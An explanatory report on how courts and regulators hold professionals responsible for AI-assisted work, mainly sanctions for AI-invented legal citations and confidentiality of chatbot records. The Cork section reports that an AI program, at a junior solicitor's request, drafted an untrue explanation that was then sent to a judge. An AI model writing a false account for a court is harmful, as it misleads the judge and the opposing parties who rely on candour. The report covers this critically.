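# Rules for AI assistance in medicine, law, engineering and finance: who signs, what is recorded, who checks and when to refuse

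## Why professions hold a named person responsible, and what AI changes

In most countries, the law reserves at least some of the work of doctors, lawyers, engineers, brokers and auditors for people with a licence. Many of these professionals now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft, research and calculate. Courts, licensing boards and regulators are working out which tasks professionals may give to AI, what records they must keep of its use, who checks the results, and when the professional or the AI must decline the job.

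AI use is already widespread. In the survey for Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 74% of 1,816 people in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields used AI several times a week, and 34% used tools their employers had not approved. These figures deserve some caution because Thomson Reuters sells AI to these professions and did not survey doctors or engineers.

The usual argument for licensing is that people who depend on professional work often cannot judge it or choose who does it. A patient cannot tell a good prescription from a bad one before she swallows the pills, and the people who drive over a bridge never chose its engineer. So the state tests practitioners in advance and reserves certain acts for those who pass, such as prescribing most strong medicines, sealing building plans, conducting someone else's lawsuit and signing a company's audit report.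 In return, licence holders take on duties that ordinary sellers do not have. They must be competent in the work they accept, keep their clients' information confidential and supervise the people who work under them. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Interdependences between AI applications and liberal professions services* (2026), an opinion that this EU advisory body adopted by 98 votes to none, names high qualifications, personal service and professional ethics as what sets the professions apart.

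On a less flattering account, licences mostly keep competitors out and fees up. Both accounts are probably true, and the second is useful to keep in mind whenever a professional body says that AI may assist its members but never replace them. The Committee noted that AI start-ups are moving into the professions' work, and wanted lawmakers to examine how far to regulate them.

A licence also attaches a name to the work, so that somebody has something to lose when the work is bad.

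### How a professional answers for bad work

Suppose a shopkeeper asks her solicitor whether she can leave her lease three years early. The solicitor says she can, with six months' notice, but overlooks a condition that the tenant must owe no rent on the day she leaves. The shopkeeper leaves with a little rent unpaid, the landlord holds her to the lease, and she owes three more years of rent.

The solicitor's licensing body can discipline her, and so can a court if the bad work came before a judge. They can discipline her for her conduct even if nobody lost money. The penalty falls on her personally and can be a reprimand, a fine, suspension or loss of her licence.

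The shopkeeper can also sue the solicitor for negligence to recover her loss. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* explains that a claimant must show that the professional owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. This standard of care is the level of skill and diligence against which a court judges a professional. In England it comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 hospital case. Under *Bolam*, professionals are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts as proper. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* pairs it with *Bolitho*, a 1998 case in which the judges added that the peers' opinion must withstand logical analysis. If most solicitors began signing AI drafts after only a glance, *Bolam* alone would tend to protect them, and a judge would need *Bolitho* to hold that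 the whole profession had become careless.

A regulator can also act against the firm. An overlooked condition in one letter is one solicitor's mistake, but forty such letters suggest that the firm failed to train its staff or check their work. The regulator can fine the firm or restrict its business for that failure, even if no client sues.

### Four kinds of rule, followed through one letter

If AI writes the letter, the rules that apply fall into four kinds. A trace rule is a duty to record or disclose what part AI played in a piece of work. A scope rule limits which tasks AI may do, or which tasks a professional may use it for. An audit rule requires AI-assisted work to be checked afterwards, in full or by sample, by someone able to act on the result. A refusal rule requires a professional, or an AI system and its provider, to decline a task or hand it to a qualified person.

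The shopkeeper first asks about her lease on the firm's website, where a chatbot answers questions about fees and opening hours. The firm has set the chatbot to refuse legal questions and pass them to a solicitor. A refusal rule also applies to the solicitor, who has never studied Scottish property law and would have had to send the shopkeeper elsewhere if the shop had been in Scotland.

She takes the job and gives the lease to the firm's AI. A scope rule lets her use it to summarise documents and draft letters, but the AI may not send advice to clients by itself. Two minutes later she has a well-written draft of a page and a half, according to which the shopkeeper can leave on six months' notice. Under a trace rule, the firm's software saves her instructions, the AI model's version and the unedited draft, and she adds a line telling the client that AI helped write the letter.

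Then the solicitor opens the lease, checks the draft against the clause on leaving early and sees that it leaves out the condition about unpaid rent. She adds the condition and signs. This is prior review, in which a qualified person checks each AI output before it takes effect. Her signature is the sign-off, by which a named person takes responsibility for the work. She could have signed without opening the lease, and the letter would have looked the same except for one missing sentence.

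In retrospective review, a qualified person checks AI outputs after they have taken effect. If a looser scope rule let the AI send letters on its own and a solicitor read them on Fridays, she might well find the missing condition, but that would help only if the shopkeeper had not yet moved out. An audit rule makes later checking compulsory. Each quarter, a partner might compare every twentieth AI-assisted letter with the lease, write to any client who got bad advice, and take the AI off leases if the same mistake kept turning up. He needs the trace to know which letters the AI drafted, so that he can sample them.

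### What AI changes

Solicitors missed conditions in leases long before computers, and juniors have always drafted letters for other people to sign, so it is fair to ask what AI changes.

AI can make poor work harder to recognise. Cécile Perrault, a tax disputes lawyer at the London firm Stewarts, points out in the *Law Gazette* that poor legal work often gives itself away through clumsy drafting or inconsistencies, while AI text is typically polished even where the reasoning is incomplete. The most notorious error is fabrication, often called hallucination, in which AI output presents something false as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Fluent text also adds to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments.

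A real letter went wrong in this way in London in March 2026. The judge in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) was deciding a routine insolvency application and asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power the court had to make one part of the order. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced text for rule 12.37(5) that gave exactly the power the firm needed, but the real rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply. Several of the program's replies included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, which the junior solicitor seems never to have done.

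The draft went to two senior colleagues just after noon on 30 March. The partner replied at 1.10pm that it looked "good to go". The senior associate gave it a cursory look, since the partner had already approved it, and passed it at 2.10pm. The judge could not find the words anywhere in the rules and asked where they came from. The firm sent a second letter that described the words as a summary of several provisions. The junior had also prepared this letter with the AI. Mullen concluded that both letters were misleading.

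On paper, the work received prior review twice. The firm's AI policy required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work. Automation bias can explain only the junior's part, because the two seniors did not know that AI was involved. They trusted a qualified colleague not to quote a rule without looking it up. In Mullen's view, they should have made clear to the junior that anyone reporting research results must say whether AI was used and whether anyone had checked its output. This amounts to a trace rule inside the firm. The court could reconstruct the episode largely because the program had kept about 59 pages of chat records.

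The case also shows how much the routes to accountability can differ. A negligence claim would have recovered next to nothing, because new solicitors got the clients substantially the order they wanted and Pinsent Masons agreed to pay the extra costs. Mullen still thought public criticism alone was too light a response. The judge considered contempt proceedings against the junior but decided they would be disproportionate, and left the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which the firm had reported itself, to deal with all three lawyers.

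The best legal AI systems now fabricate much less. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (November 2026) reports that the company's best legal configuration averaged 0.03 material fabrications per assignment over 120 assignments, compared with 0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5, from its rival Anthropic. Yet OpenAI's configuration earned full credit on only 20.8% of the assignments. To earn full credit on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark that OpenAI's product leads, work has to meet every requirement of a detailed brief. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that one invented citation brings the score to zero.

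Results outside law look similar. Epoch AI, a research group, grades models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the test in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

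In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's latest model on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Presumably they are also harder to catch. Anyone can expose an invented rule with one search, but Perrault expects the most damaging mistakes to be less obvious, such as a clause that reads well but weakens the client's position, or a summary that leaves out a qualification. The shopkeeper's missing rent condition is a mistake of this kind, which a reviewer can find only by reading the lease.

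AI can draft documents much faster than a solicitor can check them. If checking a draft against a lease properly takes forty minutes, she can check twelve in an eight-hour day, while the AI can write twelve in minutes. A firm that expects her to sign fifty a day is asking for more than 33 hours of reading, so most of it will not happen. Perrault notes that fast drafting also spreads mistakes, because an error that once affected a single matter can quickly appear in many.

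The newest AI systems can take over a whole job by working as agents, which use software tools to carry out a task of several steps without approval at each one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which its Claude Fable 5.2 model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Even for a small job, such as a letter about a lease, an agent might decide which documents matter, read them, settle the answer and write the letter. A solicitor who reviews only the letter has then reviewed only the last of those steps. British policymakers in finance have begun to ask how existing rules will work as firms move from AI that assists decisions to AI that makes them under human oversight, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement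 on liability for AI harms* (2026).

### The same duties, and what they leave open

The official starting position is that existing duties apply unchanged. The fullest statement of this for England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. AI has no legal personality in English law, so the program itself cannot be liable, and the panel thinks established law can deal with the people who use it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists the panel's examples of how a professional might be negligent: failing to investigate or test a system, not understanding its limits, giving it confidential information without protection, not telling the client about its use, or leaving it without adequate human oversight. Disclosure does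 not excuse poor oversight, as CMS's *UKJT consultation* noted of the draft, so a rule that professionals must disclose or record their use of AI cannot replace the duty to check its work.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement does not bind judges, and few AI liability cases have reached the courts, as Burges Salmon observed, so it is partly a forecast. Still, the same position appears across the professions. In medicine, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies, with reasonable care depending on the profession, the task and the situation. The European Economic and Social Committee's opinion, which covers doctors, engineers, lawyers and accountants, places primary responsibility on the professional who uses the AI, though developers remain liable too. That balance may shift, because the Taskforce's panel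 expects a developer's exposure to liability to grow with how much its system can do without people, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

Professionals could also be negligent for not using AI. The panel's examples, which Mills & Reeve also report, include a radiologist who goes without an affordable and highly effective system for spotting tumours, and an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a very large volume of similar transactions.

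Professionals seem less certain than the lawyers. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 47% put final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional. The company calls that answer unambiguous, although it fell short of a majority.

Holding a named person responsible may be enough, without detailed rules on how to check the work. A solicitor who could lose her licence has a strong reason to find her own way of checking, and detailed rules would soon go out of date. This argument has some merit, since the law has never specified how long partners must spend checking a junior's letter. American engineering boards, however, go further by requiring "responsible charge", meaning that the engineer directly controlled and supervised the work before sealing it.

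But the threat of punishment helps only where the person can do something about the risk. The partner in the *Cork* case had more than 25 years' experience and a licence to lose, yet he approved an invented rule that he could have checked in a minute. A solicitor with fifty drafts to sign, or one signing for an agent whose steps she never saw, is less able to catch such an error. Holding her responsible gives the client someone to sue but may not improve the advice. For her responsibility to reduce the risk, she might have to check every output against its sources, or only a sample, or she might need to know where the system tends to fail and have the power to stop it. A duty of reasonable skill and care is compatible with any of these, though they require vastly different amounts of work.

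## Invented case citations in court filings

American courts have nearly settled how much checking reasonable care requires for one small part of legal work, citing cases. A lawyer must read a case before citing it to a judge. The rule is older than AI and easy to follow, but solo practitioners and partners in firms of several hundred lawyers have broken it by filing citations that an AI program made up.

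### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, giving the volume and page where the reader can find each one. To persuade a judge to reject a claim, for example, they cite cases in which other judges rejected similar claims. An invented citation looks the same, but a reader who looks it up finds either no case or an unrelated one.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper in a US federal civil case certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the New York federal judge Failla took the minimum inquiry from *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 appeal ruling, which requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. In the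 terms of the lease example, Rule 11 requires prior review, and a lawyer who signs a paper states that the review took place.

The first high-profile AI case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge Castel of the same New York court sanctioned lawyers in June 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Castel attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then copied in the text of that decision, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it.

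A year later the American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' use of AI. Cushing (2025), in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, quotes its passage on court papers. Under that passage, lawyers must review AI output before they submit it and correct any errors, including misstatements of law, misleading arguments and failure to cite a controlling case.

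That duty is much wider than checking that cases exist, but judges seem to enforce that part most readily. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), on a law professors' blog, reprints a ruling in which a New York magistrate judge counted only citations that were "completely made up". He left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although he called such citations grossly misleading. Proving that a case does not exist is easier than resolving a dispute over what a real case decided, which can take pages.

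### Three rounds of AI checking and no reading

*Flycatcher* began as a trademark dispute over toys. Steven Feldman, a solo practitioner, represented one of the defendants, Affable Avenue, and in June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against it. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found that the brief cited at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations Feldman attributed to them. He emailed Feldman the list and gave him a day to tell the court. Feldman asked MacMull to check the replacement brief, then wrote that he had already informed the court. Feldman had not done so, so MacMull informed the court himself.

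At a hearing in August, Failla put Feldman under oath and asked how a quarter of the cases he cited could be invented. Feldman corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

His account of his method was hard to follow, but the outline is clear. He no longer paid for a full legal database. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library but said he had no time to go. So he found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with some AI features. He then checked his work with AI three times, running some of the arguments through vLex, the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and the brief through AI again. He suspected that one of these checks had introduced the false citations. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented them during drafting. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even on his own account, because he never read the cases.

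Feldman had already told MacMull that his tools could not verify Westlaw citations, so running the brief through more of them in three checks left those citations unverified. A better program with access to a complete database could presumably confirm that all sixty cases exist, and do it more reliably than a tired lawyer. That would still fall short under *Park v. Kim*, which is sensible because a lawyer who reads a case also learns whether it supports the argument.

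Feldman's written answer to the court's first order compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Ashurbanipal and misattributed to *Mata* a sentence from a law firm's article about the case. In August he submitted a new brief that cited another nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, although he had correctly cited the real *Himmelstein* decision in earlier papers.

Failla could punish a lawyer on her own initiative only if she found subjective bad faith, which concerns the lawyer's state of mind and requires more than carelessness. She relied on the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which applies to people who know that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. She found that Feldman knew using AI as he did would very probably produce false citations. He had a way to check them and did not use it. The inference that he knew is weakest for the first brief, where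 it rests mostly on what he admitted about his tools. By the second and third briefs, the court had warned him of the risk in writing.

She then weighed five factors that courts consider before ending a case as a punishment: bad faith, harm to the other parties, whether there was a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected the misconduct, and whether he was likely to repeat it. She gave the most weight to the pattern. On 5 February 2026 she struck out Affable's papers and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. She left the amount of damages for later.

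On 9 October, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs (National Law Review, 2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, at $575 an hour, but the judge cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman was a solo practitioner with limited means. The figures imply that MacMull spent about 73 hours on Feldman's citations. Feldman argued that this work had been unnecessary. Failla answered that courts now depend on lawyers to report false citations by the other lawyers in a case, and that MacMull had saved the court a good deal of time.

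Court filings undergo something close to a privately funded audit, because the lawyers in a case have the motive and the skill to check each other's filings. A lawyer who files false citations may have to pay for the checking.

### Whether the client should pay

Nothing in the ruling suggests that Affable knew about the citations. A company hires a lawyer because it cannot judge legal work itself, so it seems harsh for Affable to lose its case over a fault it could not have spotted.

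Failla's answer comes from *Link v. Wabash*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision under which parties are bound by what their lawyers do. The rule has some merit, because someone has to bear the consequences of a lawyer's misconduct, and the opponent did not choose that lawyer. If clients never suffered, a lawyer could also file worthless papers to gain them time.

In theory, Affable can recover its loss from Feldman. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) presumes that it would do this through a malpractice suit. Affable would have to show that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result, and then collect the money from Feldman, whose bill the judge had reduced because he could not easily pay it. Unless he has insurance that covers the claim, Affable may not recover much.

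Rule 11 also limits a penalty to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others like him. Failla wrote that she had carefully considered lesser sanctions, and her best evidence against them is that Feldman carried on after she warned him. Her opinion does not discuss removing him from the case and giving Affable a few weeks to find another lawyer. That would also have stopped the false citations, and it seems fairer when the client is innocent.

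Some clients share the blame. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a plaintiff's lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One still contained an AI program's line offering a "more coherent version of the text". The judge made the plaintiff and lawyer jointly liable for a first penalty of $10,000 and banned further motions. More AI-written motions followed anyway, and in June 2026 the judge awarded the defendants $85,056. The plaintiff had pursued a bad-faith campaign of litigation for years, so making it pay is much easier to justify than the judgment against Affable.

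### Four partners and a case nobody had read

Feldman worked alone. In Chicago, four partners at Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, had a hand in one motion.

Their client, the Chicago Housing Authority, had lost a $24 million verdict in January 2025 after a jury found that lead paint in its apartment had given two children permanent brain damage. The main dispute at trial was whether the Authority could blame other sources of lead without an expert to support the theory. Judge Cushing had ruled that it could not. In March the firm asked him to overturn the verdict and cited a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*, in which the Illinois Supreme Court had supposedly allowed this kind of evidence.

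Danielle Malaty had drafted that part with ChatGPT and had not checked it. She knew that three other partners would look at the motion before the firm filed it. Two of them worked on the draft, including the appeals specialist who led the team. Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer, gave it what he called a "final look-through" for typing errors and accuracy about the trial, but relied on the appeals specialist for the law. His assistant's template supplied the signature. Nobody had read the cases, though each of them had some reason to think somebody else had.

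Mason told Cushing that he could hardly have checked all 58 cases. The judge gave this some weight and did not insist that a lead partner personally read every case his colleagues cite. But he found it implausible that a reasonable inquiry could skip a newly discovered and highly favourable case on the very point Mason had kept losing. This standard is more practical than reading everything because it directs a busy reviewer to the citation that matters most and looks too good to be true.

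On 5 December 2025 Cushing ordered the firm to pay the opposing lawyers $49,500 and Mason to pay them $10,000. The total, $59,500, matches the 59.5 hours the children's lawyer had spent on the false citations, at $1,000 an hour. Malaty and the other two partners paid nothing, because the Illinois equivalent of Rule 11 applies to the person who signs. Illinois appeal courts disagree about whether the rule also applies to law firms, but Goldberg Segalla had accepted responsibility. Malaty had already lost her job, and another Chicago judge had sanctioned her $10 for about a dozen invalid citations in a different case.

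The client's case suffered here as well, though less than Affable's did. Cushing struck the parts of the motion that challenged his ruling on other sources of lead and the size of the damages.

Cushing most harshly criticized what happened after the opposing lawyers exposed *Mack*. Mason had 58 days to read the other cases before he appeared before the judge, and he then said three times that only one citation was false. Cushing counted fourteen misrepresentations. According to the motion, for example, the state's Supreme Court had approved a cut in damages in a case where it had in fact refused to disturb a $12 million verdict. The firm blamed AI for only two errors across three filings and never explained the rest. Some may have been human mistakes, but Cushing thought that made little difference.

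### Lawyers who sign for other lawyers

Assigning responsibility by signature can have odd results. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* covers a Kansas patent case in which five lawyers signed two briefs and none verified the citations. One had used ChatGPT. His partners had never read the briefs, but the judge held them responsible because they had signed. In Chicago, the two partners who worked on the draft were not held responsible because they had not signed it. This gives firms a reason to have as few lawyers sign as possible, which can hardly be the aim. Cushing makes a better suggestion, that the lawyer who did the work or actively supervised it should sign.

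The problem is worst for local counsel, who often sign briefs that an out-of-state lawyer wrote. American courts usually let an out-of-state lawyer appear in a single case if a locally licensed lawyer also takes part.

Keckley (2026) reports on a November 2026 decision by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware about a brief with AI-invented authorities. All three lawyers behind the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

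A Mississippi judge was stricter in June. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) reprints the ruling, in which out-of-state lawyers for both the plaintiff and the city had cited cases that do not exist. The plaintiff's local lawyer did not use AI and did not know that her colleague had. She had discussed the substance of the drafts with him but had not checked the citations. Afterwards she checked every filing in the case and reported herself to the state bar. The judge appreciated all this but still sanctioned her because a local court rule makes the resident lawyer responsible for the conduct of the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) reports that a local lawyer in Oregon had to pay $14,205.66.

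The Delaware result is more lenient, and it may be right for a lawyer who owns up at once, but it would make a poor general rule. If a local lawyer is excused because the draft arrived late, visiting lawyers have less reason to send their drafts early, and the court gets a second signature from someone who hasn't checked the filing. A local lawyer who has no time to read the cases can ask for an extension or decline to sign.

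Krebs (2026) reports in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* that a Delaware state judge ordered a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but did not penalise the firm. The opposing side spotted the false citations in five days, according to the dates in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*.

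### England: the duty on firms and their leaders

English judges rely less on the signature. The leading decision is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a claim against a London council. The claimant's side cited five fake authorities, and nobody gave an accepted explanation of where they came from (Regan, 2025, *The insider*). The case ended with a wasted costs order and referrals to the lawyers' regulators, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*.

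Mullen quotes the principles from *Ayinde* at length in the *Cork* case, about the invented insolvency rule. These principles require lawyers to check any AI research they rely on, whether their own or a colleague's, against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation website or the official law reports. The *Ayinde* judges also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures so that everyone under them complies, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. This goes further than the Illinois rule, under which Cushing could sanction the firm Goldberg Segalla without argument only because it agreed.

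In *Cork*, the court publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate, according to Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence*. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026) reports that a clear explanation and an apology could have led the court to treat the first letter as a regrettable error and do no more than make the firm bear the costs.

The chat records show how the firm missed that chance. When the judge asked where the words came from, the junior solicitor pasted the whole of the real rule into the AI program. The program correctly replied that the wording did not exist, and said the firm should frankly admit this and withdraw the claim. The junior told the program to remove an apology it had drafted, then asked it to explain why the firm had referred to rule 12.37(5) at all. The explanation it gave was untrue, on the evidence before Mullen. The senior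 associate, who believed that the junior had summarised several provisions, had the apology put back and approved the letter. A program that refused to write a false account for a court might have stopped this second letter.

American judges also weigh candour, but the fines do not track it closely. The New York lawyer who never explained her made-up citations paid $2,500. A remorseful first offender had paid $1,000 in another New York case, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). In Pennsylvania, Scott (2026), in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc*, fined a repeat offender $5,000 and ordered him to take more training. The lawyer had asked for a $950 fine, arguing that he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. The larger fine seems unlikely to make him read the cases he cites, since the earlier sanctions did not.

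### Disclosing AI use or verifying the citations

Some courts have added their own rules. Most of these require a statement either that AI helped write the filing (a trace rule) or that somebody has checked it.

A Delaware order of August 2025 requires both disclosure and verification. After a creditor cited false authorities, a magistrate judge told both sides to file a sworn certificate with any future paper that AI helped to draft. According to Ropes & Gray, the certificate must name the AI tool, identify the passages it helped with and confirm that they are accurate. Florida's Supreme Court chose verification in May 2026. According to the UNC Law Library, its amended rules require filings to include a verification that the authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate, whether or not anyone used AI.

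If lawyers disclose which AI tool they used and for which passages, readers know where to look, and a judge has somewhere to start when a citation turns out to be false. The Mississippi local lawyer and the two senior solicitors in *Cork* did not know that a colleague had used AI, and they might have checked more carefully if they had. However, AI is now part of ordinary research services, so lawyers may soon have to attach the same statement to every filing, and judges will stop reading it. Dishonest lawyers will leave it out. Lawyers may also worry about revealing how they prepared a case, which raises questions about the confidentiality of chatbot exchanges.

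Requiring verification addresses the harm directly, because a false quotation misleads a judge just as badly when a tired associate typed it as when AI produced it. Many of the Chicago errors may have been human errors like this. A specific rule also removes some excuses, although Rule 11 already requires verification and a lawyer who ignores one certificate can ignore another. Mason argued that the Illinois rule gave no guidance on what reading a document involves. The Pennsylvania repeat offender argued that the judge's standing order on AI did not clearly demand "human verification only", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026). Florida's wording would have defeated Mason's argument but perhaps not the other, because it might let a lawyer say that a program did the verifying.

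For court filings, a rule requiring verification seems better than one requiring disclosure of AI use, and courts could improve it by stating that a person must read each cited authority. Disclosure is probably more useful inside a firm, where the colleague who receives the draft can still fix it.

### When the judge makes the mistake

According to UNC Law Library, at least one judge has cited fake cases. Rule 11 does not cover judges' rulings, because it binds the people who present papers to a court. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy on AI holds judges accountable alongside lawyers, but a losing party who finds an invented case in a ruling must still appeal or ask the judge to withdraw the ruling.

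A judge can also adopt a lawyer's error, as nearly happened in *Cork*. Nobody opposed the application, so there was no one like MacMull to read the firm's citations. Judges deal with such papers between other work, usually without a hearing. Mullen knew that part of the rules well and caught the invented rule because a clear power to make the order was surprising. A less specialised judge might have made the order.

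Castel worried in *Mata* that litigants would one day defy a ruling by pretending to doubt that it was genuine. Rulings that cite invented cases would make that pretence easier.

### What the count of cases can show

Most figures on the problem come from a public database run by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company blog. The total was about 712 in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that judges wrote about 90% of those decisions that year.

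Charlotin compiles *AI Hallucination Cases* partly from cases that readers send in, and he also promotes his own automated reference checker there. Other counts are lower. UNC Law Library found that in early June 2026, when his database held 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put its warning about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw had put its own on 797.

Even as a minimum, the number shows that the problem is common. In June, lawyers accounted for about 40% of the American cases, and people representing themselves for the other 60%. Researchers can also use the decisions to compare how courts respond.

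The database cannot show how often AI invents citations or what share of court filings contain invented citations. It includes only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings had no false citations or how many false citations went unnoticed. About two thirds of the American cases in June were federal, although state courts hear far more lawsuits. This is probably mainly because federal rulings are easier to find, rather than because lawyers in federal court are more careless.

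OpenAI's tests indicate that the best legal systems now fabricate very little, so the steep rise in cases does not mean that AI is getting worse. More people use AI, many of them use free or older programs, and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented citations. Rulings also lag behind the mistakes. Cushing's order came nearly nine months after the Chicago motion, and Failla's default judgment came more than seven months after Feldman's first brief, so many of the decisions that Charlotin added in 2026 concern programs that lawyers used in 2025.

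## Whether conversations with a chatbot stay confidential in court

In the *Cork* case, the court learned from chat records where the law firm's invented rule had come from. Opposing lawyers often want to read such records too, because the records can reveal what a litigant privately thinks of his own case. In the United States, a litigant who wants to withhold them mostly relies on attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine.

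Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers. It covers only communications between client and lawyer that both keep confidential and that serve to obtain or give legal advice. Judges apply these conditions strictly because privilege keeps relevant evidence out of court. A client who repeats the lawyer's advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege.

Work-product protection lets each side prepare for a lawsuit without the other side reading its notes. It covers material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit or are already in one. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers what the parties themselves prepare as well as what their lawyers prepare. An opponent who shows a substantial need can sometimes get the factual parts, but hardly ever a lawyer's opinions and strategy. Sharing the material is less likely to end this protection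 than to end privilege. The protection usually ends only if the material goes to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on to one.

If a driver emails her lawyer an account of a crash, privilege covers the email. The lawyer's note about which witness seems unreliable is work product. Neither protection covers the facts of the crash, so the other side can still ask the driver what happened.

### A defendant who planned his defence with Claude

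In 2025 Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He had lawyers, but he used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports on the facts and legal arguments he might use in his defence. He typed in some things his lawyers had told him and later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

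His lawyers claimed both protections. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, rejected both claims in what he believed was the first American ruling on the question.

The simplest problem with the privilege claim was that Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff thought was enough to defeat it. He said privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a licensed human who owes the client duties and can face discipline. Some commentators had compared using Claude to using an online word processor, but he answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either.

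He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accept, Anthropic collected their prompts and Claude's replies, used both for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner therefore also gave up any privilege over what his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude.

The last condition, the purpose of getting legal advice, was harder to decide. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude to talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it could arguably have counted as their agent. American courts already treat some outside professionals this way, such as an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's books.

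Work-product protection failed for a similar reason. The lawyers had not asked for the documents, and they conceded that the documents later affected their strategy but did not reflect it at the time. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that this departs from recent civil rulings, unrelated to AI, that protect material a party prepares for itself.

In May a jury convicted Heppner on four charges, including securities fraud. *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date. He reportedly plans to appeal. If he challenges the ruling on his Claude documents, a higher court may review it.

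### Civil cases that came out the other way

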